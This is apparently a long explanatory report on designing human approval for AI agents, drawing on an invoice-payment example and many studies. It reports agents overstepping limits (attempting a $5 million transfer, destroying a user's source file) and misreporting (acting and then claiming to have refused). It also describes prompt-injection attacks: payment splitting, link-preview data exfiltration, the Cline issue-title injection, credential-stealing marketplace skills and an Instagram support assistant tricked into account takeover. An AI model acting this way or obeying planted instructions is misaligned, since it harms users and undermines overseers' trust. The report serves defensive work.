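The $4,800 payment to supplier 1042, which the earlier policy allowed, would now need approval because a review costs $2 and prevents an average loss of $2.40. Reviewing a $900 payment prevents an average loss of only 45 cents, so the agent can make that payment without approval.

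The threshold is very sensitive to d, and real reviewers may do much worse than 50%. Anthropic reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent, and researchers replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. They weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than usual. With d = 0.136, the invoice agent's threshold would rise to about $14,700.

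A review that seldom catches anything is of little use, so it is correct, as far as the calculation goes, to ask worse reviewers less often. But the payments are just as risky as before, so the company should find a better way to check them or lower the amount the agent can pay.

The number of requests also affects how often reviewers refuse dangerous actions. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, and about 5% after 50 or more requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer whose attention declines after the first 25 requests. When the system asked for approval of every action, 57% of the dangerous ones went ahead, compared with 42% when it asked about 64% of actions. The fatigue curve is an assumption, so the exact figures mean little, but each request takes attention away from later ones.

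The formula compares only allowing an action and asking for approval. Forbidding is better when the action would lose more than it saves, even after review. Suppose that one in a hundred requests to change a supplier's bank details is fraudulent, that each undetected fraud costs $50,000, and that the reviewer catches half. The average loss after review is $250 per request, and the agent saves only a few minutes of typing. An employee should instead phone the supplier and make the change by hand.

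### Split payments and combined steps

Suppose a dishonest supplier gains control of the agent by hiding instructions in an invoice and wants to steal $39,000. A person would review a single payment of that size but not ten payments of $3,900, because reviewing each of the smaller payments prevents an average loss of only $1.95.

The $10,000 daily limit stops this. After two payments, the day's total is $7,800. The third would bring it to $11,700, so the payment service holds that payment until a person approves it. Whatever payment sizes the thief picks, the company can't lose more than $10,000 a day without approval, though it could still lose $50,000 over a working week if nobody noticed. The company could also add a weekly limit for each supplier, or apply the $4,000 threshold to a supplier's running total.

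The theft also shows why p isn't a fixed rate. The assumed value of 0.001 describes ordinary invoices. Once the supplier controls the agent, nearly every payment the agent proposes for that supplier is wrong, so p is close to 1 and the threshold falls to about $4. The company can't apply that threshold only to attacks, because it doesn't know which payments are attacks. Attackers who learn the company's threshold will keep their payments below it, so small payments become riskier once the company stops reviewing them.

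The company can estimate p better from details that the invoice's text can't change, such as whether the company has paid the supplier before, whether anyone has recently changed the bank details, and whether the amount matches a purchase order. A $500 payment to an account that someone changed yesterday may need review more than a routine $5,000 payment.

Harmless steps can also add up to a harmful sequence without involving any money. An agent may have good reason to read a payroll file and good reason to contact an outside website, but if it does one after the other, the website may receive the payroll data. *STAC* (2025) and *AgentHazard* (2026) both test agents on sequences of individually acceptable steps and find that agents often complete the harmful sequence. Checking each tool call separately cannot catch such sequences.

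Waghmare and Sufi tested a check that tracks what the agent has done. Once the agent has read any data, it needs approval for every call that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied the check to recordings of earlier agent runs, including 29 successful attacks in which they could identify the harmful action. It would have flagged all 29 for approval, while a simpler rule that required approval for any change, but not for reading, would have flagged 18. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the check required 1,904 approvals, only nine more than the simpler rule. All 11 of the extra attacks it caught involved visits to web pages, so the test provides little evidence about other kinds of action sequence.

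Mistakes can also combine when an agent builds on an earlier error that nobody noticed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds this effect to a simple cost model. When the average harm from an action is about a third of the cost of reviewing it, the cheapest policy is to review nothing if errors don't spread, but about a fifth of actions if they spread at the rate the book assumes.

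### How well models recognise risky actions

A company may not be able to rely on models to classify which actions are dangerous. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of models from 2023 to early 2025. The models identified risky actions as dangerous more than 98% of the time when the actions were described in general terms, and 60–88% of the time when given the full record of an agent's steps. When the models had to act as the agent themselves, they behaved completely safely in only 5–26% of cases.

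Newer models do better but still make serious mistakes. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should carry out one task in each pair and hold back from the other, which differs in a single detail. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. The models were no more careful when a task would change something (they correctly held back 58.5% of the time) than when it only asked for information (61.8%). In 2.6% of the runs where they should have held back, they acted and then claimed to have refused. Three models tried to send a $5 million bank transfer and failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money.

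Shang and colleagues tested 20 models on 1,249 variations of risky situations. Frontier models acted unsafely in 5–7% of cases when there was a safe way to do what the user wanted, and in 27–40% when there wasn't. They also took 86 cases in which a model had acted safely and removed the chance for anyone to review the action before it took effect. The model then acted unsafely in 45 of them. This is evidence against letting an agent decide when to skip a review, since its own caution matters most when nobody else is checking.

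An agent can also cause harm while producing a correct result. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks a coding agent to merge one file into another, using a script that can run repeatedly without adding the same text twice. The agent empties the source file so that there is nothing left to add. The merged file is correct, but the user has lost the original. Frontier agents, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, completed 95% of the benchmark's 150 tasks, but only 37% without causing the harm in question. Chen and colleagues chose tasks on which weaker models had already caused harm, so the rate of harm in everyday use should be much lower.

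### Who should classify an action

A tool's developer knows what it does and can label it before anyone uses it. For example, the Model Context Protocol lets developers mark a tool as read-only or destructive. But experts can disagree about the labels. Waghmare and Sufi converted these marks for 481 tools to their own five-level scale of reversibility, and the results differed from their draft ratings for 118 tools. When one of them later reviewed 148 of the draft ratings with an AI's help, 75 stayed the same and most of the others went up. The developer also can't know whether a particular file is a spare copy or the only one.

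Many users never write suitable rules for which actions need their approval. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) notes that they rarely list which actions are off-limits, and many probably keep permissive defaults such as OpenClaw's. People who write rules often use them to avoid approval requests. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 nearly half of the active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with approval requests switched off.

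An agent is a poor judge of its own reliability, even though it has the most information about the task, and it is a worse judge when an attacker controls it. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) asked eight models to make predictions and then decide whether to act on them or refer them to a person. Some would act when they were only about 54% likely to be right, while others would refer the decision even above 90%. The models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the conditions tested. Training one of them to reason through the consequences of each choice made its decisions nearly perfect, but only when the researchers told it how accurate its predictions were.

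A second model can be more objective than the agent about the agent's own actions. Tang and colleagues found that a separate checker built on the same model as the agent cut risky actions by 55.3%. Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval requests with a classifier, which sees the user's messages and the proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so they can't sway its decision. Anthropic reports that in a test on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, the classifier missed 17%. In these cases it usually recognised the danger but treated a vague request as consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

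Adding more reviewer models can make approval decisions worse. On 1,215 requests that Jing and colleagues took from existing access-control systems, the best reviewer model wrongly approved one. Adding a second reviewer prevented that mistake but also rejected 171 legitimate requests.

*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a workable way to decide which actions need approval when an agent browses the web. The developer marks each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs approval, scrolling never does, and a second model decides whether uncertain cases, such as clicking a button, need it.

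The invoice company could adapt this by writing its prohibitions and payment limits in code, so that neither the agent nor the second model could relax them. Either could still refer a payment below $4,000 to a person if it looked odd. An attacker who fooled both could steal no more than the limits allow, and a false alarm would take three minutes of the bookkeeper's time.

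## Designing an approval a person can judge

Suppose the policy check refers the invoice agent's $12,000 payment to a bookkeeper. By the expected-loss rule, the review is worth its cost only if the bookkeeper catches enough of the bad payments. Whether the bookkeeper does depends on what the approval request shows, how it arrives, how many requests came before it, and what the software does with the answer.

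### What the request shows

The policy check should trigger the approval request, because an instruction in the prompt to ask before paying can fail. OpenClaw lets the operator require approval for every shell command or only for commands missing from the permitted list. Another setting requires approval for code written directly into a command, even if the program that runs it is on the list.

OpenClaw's request shows the command, the folder, the agent's name and the location of the program. These details are accurate, but the person approving the request also needs to know what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file damage by agents, and user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the request told them too little (some reports involved both). For example, a request to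 run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script could contain anything.

For the $12,000 payment, a better request might look like this:

```
PAY $12,000 to supplier 1042 (Hartley Plumbing)

Account:     ends 4471, on file since 2024, no recent change
Invoice:     8830, received today
Order:       no matching purchase order
Paid today:  $4,800; this would bring the total to $16,800
Undo:        only if the supplier or the bank agrees
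Asked by:    invoice agent, working for Maria in finance
Expires:     5 p.m. today; no answer means no payment

[Pay once]   [Refuse]   [Refuse and stop the agent]
```

The missing purchase order is probably the most useful line, because it gives the bookkeeper something specific to check. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends making clear what an action's consequences are and whether it can be undone. It also recommends letting users choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach, which is why there is a third button.

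Sometimes the right decision is to approve an action with a change, such as a different dollar amount. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand an action back to a person, who changes the details or adds information before it runs.

### Who writes the description

The payment system and the company's own records, not the agent, supply every line of this request. If the agent wrote the description, the bookkeeper would be approving the agent's account of the payment, which could be wrong for the same reason as the payment, such as a misread invoice. Researchers have also demonstrated requests designed to mislead the approver.

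Banks already had this problem, because malware on a customer's computer can change what the screen shows. OWASP, a software security organisation, calls its principle for bank approvals "What You See Is What You Sign" in its *Transaction Authorization Cheat Sheet*. The bank's server generates the details, and the customer should be able to recognise the target account and the amount. According to the FIDO Alliance's *Transaction Confirmation White Paper* (2020), European payment rules also require the payer to see the amount and payee, and they tie the authorisation to both.

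*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested the same principle on agents. The paper's system sends each tool call through a gateway, a program on a separate computer that the agent can't control. The gateway writes the approval request from the call's actual arguments and puts the agent's explanation in a box marked as untrusted. The researchers had 15 language models act as approvers for 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones.

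The models refused 30% of the harmful requests when they saw only the agent's description, and 98% when they saw the gateway's version. In one case, the agent's description left out one of an email's two recipients. All 15 models approved the request when they saw that description and refused it when they saw the gateway's version, which listed both recipients.

Because the approvers were models, the 98% isn't an estimate for people. A person on their fortieth request of the day may not read the list of recipients. But the result for the agent's description should apply to people too, since nobody can notice a recipient that the request doesn't mention. The gateway's version also led the models to refuse 16% of the harmless requests, mostly because they objected to the researchers' placeholder text in place of real messages. Excluding those refusals, the rate was 2%.

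It is less clear whether the agent's explanation belongs on the request. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver who believes whatever the agent writes. Attacks succeeded 54% of the time when this approver saw the explanation and 5% of the time when it didn't. The rate was also 54% when the agent wrote the whole request. The 15 models, however, decided almost identically with and without the explanation. People might behave like the simulated approver or like the models, so leaving the explanation out seems safer for payments.

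Trusted code can also show the approver too little. In another simulation, approvers who saw only the payee and amount let through 20% of attacks, compared with 6% when they saw the full request, because the harm was sometimes in a field they couldn't see.

### The channel, silence and expiry

The request has to reach someone with the authority to refuse it, through a channel the agent can't answer. OpenClaw can send requests as direct messages to named approvers on Discord, who can approve or refuse with buttons. With ClawBands, an approval plug-in for OpenClaw, the agent itself asks the user yes or no on WhatsApp and Telegram and relays the answer, according to Security Boulevard's *ClawBands GitHub Project Looks to Put Human Controls on OpenClaw AI Agents*. An agent that has gone wrong would therefore handle both the question and the reply.

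Kodathala and colleagues argue that an approval protects an action only if someone who controls the agent can't produce the approval. They cite an experiment in which an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset and both times accepted it from the stranger who had requested the reset.

Asking for approval on a separate phone gave no measurable advantage in the tests over asking in a trusted window on the agent's own computer. But the tests never let the attacker control that computer's display, the situation in which a phone would help most.

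If nobody answers before the time limit, OpenClaw treats the request as denied. By default, it also refuses when it can't reach anyone to ask, though the operator can set it to run the command anyway. Refusal is a good default for a payment, since someone can make it later. Refusal is more awkward when an agent is halfway through moving a set of files, so the agent should ask for approval before starting that kind of job.

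Once the bookkeeper approves the payment, the software has to make that payment and no other. The gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built does this in four steps:

1. It stores the proposed tool call and calculates a digest, a short code that changes if any detail of the call changes.
2. It shows the request on the approver's phone.
3. The phone signs the digest with a cryptographic key that never leaves the device.
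4. The gateway runs the stored call once. If the agent sends a version with different details, the gateway rejects it.

Many common tools for building agents don't fully prevent an action from changing between approval and execution. Kodathala and colleagues tested eight approval mechanisms for this problem. Three prevented it, one did so partly, and four did not. In five of the eight, restoring a run to an earlier state allowed a single approval to be used twice.

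Even an exact match can be wrong if circumstances change. If the bookkeeper approves the payment at 10 a.m. and a colleague pays the same invoice by hand at noon, the company will pay twice if the agent's call runs that afternoon. OWASP recommends that each approval cover one operation and expire after a limited time.

### How closely people read requests

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) summarises research from before AI agents on how people respond to phone permissions and browser warnings. The research found that displaying a request doesn't ensure that users understand it, that repeated warnings get less attention over time, and that people monitor automation less closely when they are busy with something else.

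A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated recommendation instead of checking it. An approval request is, in effect, a recommendation to approve. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, note that reliable systems can encourage complacency. One regular AI user they interviewed reported checking the system's work at first but stopping once it seemed to be doing a good job.

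The largest body of data on approvals comes from Claude Code. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of the tool's permission requests, compared with 93% in an earlier post. About 5% of active command-line users had a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% had rules almost as broad, such as allowing any Python code. 62% of users had either run Claude Code with approvals switched off or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

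A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of all requests. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, who refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, is better evidence of carelessness because the right answer was known.

People also supervise differently as they gain experience. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy* summarises Anthropic data showing that full automatic approval rose from 20% of sessions among new users to more than 40% among users with at least 750 sessions. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They may be watching for trouble instead of approving each step. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's text, adds that manual approval was the default, so some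 of the rise may come from users changing the settings to suit themselves.

People who review an agent's work carefully don't always review its actions carefully. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't, so awareness alone is unlikely to solve the problem.

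People may also miss problems without realising it. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect. The participants readily noticed faulty work when a check visibly failed, but often missed defects that caused no visible failure, while remaining highly confident.

The non-developers in Yan's experiment saw requests in plain language. Those who reviewed every action approved 40% of the actions that went beyond the task. The rate was 88% for phoning the airport to confirm a flight, 35% for permanently deleting an old timesheet and 21% for posting publicly that the user was travelling. Some of these approvals probably weren't mistakes, since a traveller might want the phone call, but the approvals of the deletion are harder to explain.

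### A month of requests

Suppose an agent sends a reviewer 300 requests a day for 22 working days, and one in 1,000 is harmful. That makes 6,600 requests a month, of which 6.6 are harmful. A tired reviewer who catches 30% of the harmful ones misses about 4.6.

Now suppose the company sends the reviewer only 20 requests a day, including 80% of the harmful ones. The reviewer now has time to read them and catches 90% of the harmful requests that arrive.

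| Harmful actions per month | 300 requests a day | 20 requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed by the agent | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Shown to the reviewer | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| Caught | 2.0 | 4.8 |
| Get through | 4.6 | 1.8 |

Of the 1.8 that get through, the reviewer never sees 1.3 and misses 0.5. If s is the share of harmful actions that reach the reviewer and d is the share of those that the reviewer catches, the share that gets through is

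1 − s × d.

If d is 90%, the shorter list does better as long as it includes more than a third of the harmful actions. It also gives the reviewer more time for each request. In the 50 minutes it takes to review 300 requests at ten seconds each, a reviewer could spend two and a half minutes on each of 20 requests.

All these numbers are assumptions, and the 90% is the most optimistic. If the reviewer with 300 requests catches 5% of the harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did late in their sessions, 6.3 get through each month. If the reviewer with 20 requests catches 17%, as the testers did early in their sessions, 5.7 get through. Shortening the list would then prevent about half a harmful action a month. To do much better, the company would also have to make the requests easier to judge.

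### Comparing the remedies

The best way to send fewer requests is to remove permissions that the agent doesn't need. Standing rules can also reduce the number, but seeing fewer requests didn't make Yan's participants stricter. Those who wrote their own rules saw about 11 requests instead of 18, and approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. The comparison isn't clean, because people who had chosen "never" for a type of action weren't asked about it.

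A person can also approve a plan for the whole task before the agent starts. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that they read plans more closely. However, they may reject many plans because they want a different design, and the figure doesn't show how many dangerous plans they catch. A plan also offers little protection unless a policy check blocks steps that aren't in it. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes the dominant practice as letting the agent work from start to finish and then inspecting the result. That is fine for a draft report, but it comes too late to stop a payment.

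With two reviewers, an action goes ahead only if both approve. If each caught 30% of harmful requests independently, together they would catch 51%, and 3.2 a month would get through instead of 4.6. Real reviewers see the same request and may each rely on the other, so the gain would probably be smaller. A second reviewer helps more if the two think differently. When Turan had language models play different kinds of reviewer, the cautious one rated 45 of 125 actions as safe and the pragmatic one 87. The main benefit may be protection against dishonest users, who would need a colleague to agree.

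If actions are delayed and can be undone, nobody has to approve the harmless ones. The company could hold outgoing emails for ten minutes, or send payments in one batch at the end of the day, so that anyone who noticed a mistake had time to cancel. Claude Code takes a similar approach when it lets the agent edit project files without asking, because developers can review the edits in version control, which keeps earlier versions. But somebody still has to notice the mistake, and the participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study often missed errors that produced no visible failure.

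The remedy with the most data is a second model that screens actions. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code works in two stages. A fast filter flags anything suspicious, including 8.5% of harmless actions. The classifier then reasons about each flagged action, which reduces the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4% but also lets through more of the dangerous ones. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks a person.

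The classifier's miss rate depends heavily on the test. It missed 11% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic showed to its testers. But Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that the classifier missed 81% in a test of 128 deliberately ambiguous situations, partly because many risky changes were file edits that it didn't check. The table applies each miss rate to the 6.6 harmful actions in the example.

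| Test of the classifier | Missed | Would get through per month |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 artificial data leaks | 5.7% | 0.4 |
| Dangerous commands shown to testers | 11% | 0.7 |
| 52 real actions beyond what the user wanted | 17% | 1.1 |
| 128 deliberately ambiguous situations | 81% | 5.3 |

At a rate of 0.4%, the classifier would also wrongly block about 26 harmless actions a month. The agent would usually try another way.

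Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it was making the classifier the default.

A company could combine the two, with a model screening every action and a person deciding the doubtful ones. In one version of Yan's experiment, a model allowed 8 of the 18 actions and referred the other 10 to the participants, including all seven that went beyond the task. The participants still approved those seven 46% of the time. Good screening alone therefore doesn't justify the 90% in the example. The request also has to show why the model referred the action, but Yan's requests deliberately made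 no recommendation.

### Protection or blame

People disagree about whether approval protects anyone or mainly makes the reviewer responsible for what the agent does. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* takes the sceptical side. If the $12,000 payment turns out to be fraudulent, the company can say that a person authorised it, even if that person had 300 requests to answer and ten seconds for each. Anthropic similarly complains that permission requests put the burden of review on users who face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day.

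Reviewers may also accept this responsibility too readily. Yan's participants reported a high sense of control in all three versions of the experiment, including the one that let the most excessive actions through.

The sceptics generally still want people involved, but in a different role. In *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board (an international body that monitors the financial system), fraud specialist Stephen T argues that live review can't keep up with the number of actions agents take. He also warns that attackers can wear reviewers down with large numbers of harmless requests. He wants people to set the limits, review exceptions and check a sample of decisions, while software outside the model enforces the limits.

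Still, even inattentive reviewers stop some harm. Yan's participants who reviewed every action blocked about 60% of the overreaching ones, all of which would have gone ahead without approval. A person may also know something that isn't in any record, such as that a plumber never turned up. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, and says its classifier is no substitute for careful review of them. According to the Singapore Consensus, Microsoft would refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to a person.

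The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The sceptics' evidence comes mostly from long streams of routine requests, while the defenders want people to make a few important decisions. The invoice company can accept both arguments by letting software handle the $900 payments and asking the bookkeeper about the $12,000 one.

That still doesn't settle who bears the loss when the bookkeeper is wrong. Stephen T compares the problem to bank fraud in which a criminal tricks a customer into sending the money. The customer authorised the payment, but people still argue over whether the bank should reimburse it. He expects similar disputes over agents and wants records that show who authorised what, within which limits, and what the agent then did.

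A signed approval like the one Kodathala and colleagues built would settle some of these disputes. If the bookkeeper approved $1,200 and the agent paid $12,000, the signature would show that the approval was for a different payment. It can't show that the bookkeeper read the request, and it shows what was on the screen only if the page displayed the request accurately.

It seems fair to hold a reviewer responsible for a decision only if they had the relevant facts, enough time and the authority to refuse. Otherwise, responsibility should fall mainly on the company that designed the process. The company should store each request exactly as the reviewer saw it, along with how many others that person had answered that day, so that the two situations can be told apart later. It should also measure how often its reviewers catch harmful requests, which it can do by occasionally planting a fake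 one.

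## What happens when someone steers or misuses the agent

An attacker looks for an action that the agent can take and nobody will question. In the 2026 incidents, narrow permissions would have stopped the attacks that used a permission the task didn't need. When the task did need the permission, narrow permissions could only have limited the damage. Approval worked when the right person was asked and could see that something was wrong, but often neither was true.

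### Data that leaves with an ordinary reply

Messaging apps such as Telegram show a small preview of any link in a message. To build it, the app has to visit the address. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps*, from an AI security company, showed how an attacker can use this to steal data from an OpenClaw user:

1. The attacker hides an instruction in a web page or other material that the agent will read.
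2. The agent follows it and includes a link to the attacker's site in its reply to the user, with private data at the end of the address.
3. Telegram visits the address to build the preview, and the attacker reads the data in the site's log.

The user doesn't have to click anything. In PromptArmor's test, the log contained a name and an API key. OpenClaw was vulnerable with its default Telegram settings, though PromptArmor only demonstrated the attack and reported no thefts.

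To send the data, this attack needs only permission to answer the user, which no owner would take away. The agent didn't need approval, because nobody treats a reply as a high-risk action. Asking for approval might not help, since a request that displayed the link in the same chat could trigger the preview. A network filter on the agent's computer would also miss the leak if it allowed Telegram, because the connection to the attacker's site comes from Telegram.

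The Hacker News covered the finding alongside CNCERT's March warning about OpenClaw. The recommended controls included running OpenClaw in a container and closing its management port to the internet, but neither affects this route. One line in OpenClaw's configuration does stop it by turning off link previews, so the data can leak only if the user clicks the link. Two years earlier, Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about AI security, had passed on the same warning about Slack and Discord, along with Slack's setting for preventing the problem.

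Willison also coined the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally, as Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, explains. Removing any of the three prevents this kind of theft. The preview leak shows that external communication is harder to block than it looks. It is often easier to limit the agent's access to private data, for example by keeping credentials away from an agent that browses the web.

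Krebs on Security describes another attack, which used a permission that the agent could easily have done without. Cline, which makes a coding assistant, had an AI agent sort problem reports filed on GitHub, and any GitHub user could start the agent by filing one. On 28 January 2026, an attacker filed a report with an instruction in its title to install a package. After exploiting several more flaws, the attacker got a malicious package into an official Cline update, which installed OpenClaw, with full system access, on thousands of computers without their owners' consent.

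Sorting reports requires permission only to read them and perhaps to add labels. If the agent had been unable to install software, the worst result of the title would probably have been a missorted report.

### How often planted instructions work

The 0.5% and 8.5% success rates that OpenClaw's maintainers cite come from a contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), in which 464 participants attacked 13 models. Participants controlled one piece of outside text, such as an email, and tried to make the agent take a specific harmful action related to its task. In one scenario, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and the attacker wants the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

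The low rates are per attempt. Attackers succeeded at least once against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts but hid it, as the contest required, in only about half of those. An attacker who wants an irreversible payment may not care whether the user finds out afterwards, so the 16% is the relevant figure for that attacker.

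The 44 attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, also worked 44–81% of the time when Dziemian and colleagues tried them on each of the other models. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know which model an agent uses. However, the study's participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Real attackers seldom have this information.

By autumn 2026, attacks saved from the contest succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. To test whether the problem was nearly solved, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the human attackers with 16 AI agents that shared notes on what had worked (*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, 2026). For each of 100 scenarios, the agents had up to 320 tries at making the target model call an unrelated tool. For example,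 when a user books a tutoring session, the planted text is meant to make the model record a blood pressure reading.

The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which at least one try succeeded.

| Model under attack | Weaker attacker (Gemini 3.8 Flash), 150 tries | Stronger attacker (Gemini 4 Argon), 150 tries | Stronger attacker, 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
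| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 93% | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 93% | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 97% | 99% | 99% |

Gemini 4 Argon looks immune in the first column but fails a third of the scenarios in the last, so a good test result is weak evidence of how a model will do against a better attacker. The bottom three models, which are open-weight, failed almost everywhere. They matter for OpenClaw because its users choose their own model.

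These rates probably overstate the danger to users of Google's products, because Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences that run outside the model. They also chose harmless target actions, so that they could measure whether a model follows the wrong person's instructions separately from whether it recognises harm. A model that would record a blood pressure reading might still refuse to forward an inbox, although several harmless actions can cause harm in combination.

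The stronger attacker had an advantage partly because it was better at making the unwanted tool call look necessary for the user's task. A person asked to approve the call might well accept the same explanation, which is another reason to leave the agent's explanation out of an approval request.

Even a failed attack can disrupt an agent's work. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of 19 models from October, judged 19.6% of attacked runs to be compromised. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a lower rate, 8.4%, but completed only 53% of its tasks under attack, compared with 75% without an attack.

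OpenClaw's own defaults add little protection. Zheng and colleagues cite a study in which the defaults stopped an average of 17% of attacks across 47 scenarios. In another study they cite, attackers worked in several steps to plant lasting instructions in the agent's workspace, and succeeded 95.5% of the time, even against models that were highly resistant to a single injected message. These attacks relied on the agent's permission to edit its own standing files. The agent rereads those files on later runs, so changing them is much like changing its permissions, and the owner should forbid such edits or at least make the agent get approval first.

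### Malicious skills

An attacker doesn't have to sneak a malicious skill past the owner, because the owner installs it. The security company Koi checked all 2,857 skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace, and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign (*ClawHavoc*, 2026). By 16 February, the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi's count of malicious skills had reached 824.

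Security companies' counts of malicious skills vary. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) cites one company that had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts by 5 February, 677 of them to one account. Publishing a skill required only a text file and an account more than a week old.

Most of the skills in the campaign posed as something popular, such as a cryptocurrency wallet tracker or a tool for summarising videos. Their instructions said that another program had to be installed first, and that program stole passwords, browser data and the contents of cryptocurrency wallets. Trend Micro, another security company, followed one version of the attack on a Mac and found several points where somebody could have stopped it:

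1. The agent read the instructions and decided whether to follow them. Claude Opus 4.5 recognised the trick and stopped. GPT-4o either installed the program silently or kept asking the user to install a "driver".
2. The program failed the Mac's own security check, but the user could insist on running it.
3. A fake dialogue box asked for the user's password.
4. The Mac asked whether the program could control Finder, its file manager. OpenClaw users might already have given that permission.

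A user who went through all of this had several chances to refuse. But they wanted the skill, and each request looked like one more step in setting it up, with no mention of stealing passwords. Trend Micro recommends testing skills on a separate machine and running agents in containers. The thief would then get only what was in the container, so the user's real passwords would be safe as long as they weren't stored there.

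Other skills went after different things:

| Skill | What the publisher wanted | Permission used | What would have stopped or limited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather tool | The agent's stored credentials | Reading OpenClaw's settings file | Keeping credentials out of the skill's reach |
| Search tool for a betting market | Remote control of the computer | Running shell commands | No shell access for a search tool |
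| Financial adviser | Commission on its recommendations | Fetching product data and giving advice | Checking which sites the skill contacts |
| Cryptocurrency launch tool | A profit at other buyers' expense | Sending payments | A spending limit and a list of approved recipients |

Koi found the first two, and least privilege works well against both. A weather tool needs internet access but not passwords, and a search tool doesn't need a shell. An approval request probably wouldn't have revealed that the search tool was malicious, because its publisher had hidden one malicious line among hundreds of lines of working code.

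The other two come from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, and they are harder to prevent. The financial adviser skill downloaded a list of about 60 products from its publisher's site and told the agent always to use the referral links in it. The publisher could change the list at any time after installation. An adviser normally looks up and recommends products, so the skill needed no unusual permission. A user who had to approve each recommendation would have seen normal advice.

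The launch tool had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency in the publisher's wallet. The publisher then bought a new token at the lowest price, before any agent received its tokens, and could sell to outside buyers who mistook the agents' activity for real demand. A payment request might not have deterred users, since they had installed the skill to take part in the launch. A spending limit would at least have capped how much each user put in.

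The marketplace began screening skills with two scanners after the February reports. Unit 42 still found five malicious skills that the scanners hadn't blocked between February and May. One got through because 22 megabytes of padding made it larger than the files many scanners will examine. OpenClaw deleted all five, and NVIDIA has since joined the screening.

Scanners also disagree about which skills are suspicious. Zheng and colleagues cite a study that ran three scanners on 67,453 skill submissions. Only one scanner had flagged more than 80% of the suspicious skills, and all three agreed on just 0.69%. Passing one scanner therefore isn't strong evidence of safety, though some of the flags may be false alarms, so the figures don't show how many malicious skills get through. ClawHub hosted more than 56,000 skills by July, according to *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026), which is too many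 for anyone to read. A user deciding whether to install a skill usually has to rely on its description, which the attacker wrote if the skill is malicious.

### A support agent with power over every account

In March 2026, Meta introduced an AI support assistant, partly to help Instagram users who had lost access to their accounts. Attackers found that they could gain access to other people's accounts by asking the assistant. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video of the method. The attacker connected from near the target's home town, requested a password reset and told the assistant to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a code to that address, and the attacker used the code to set a new password.

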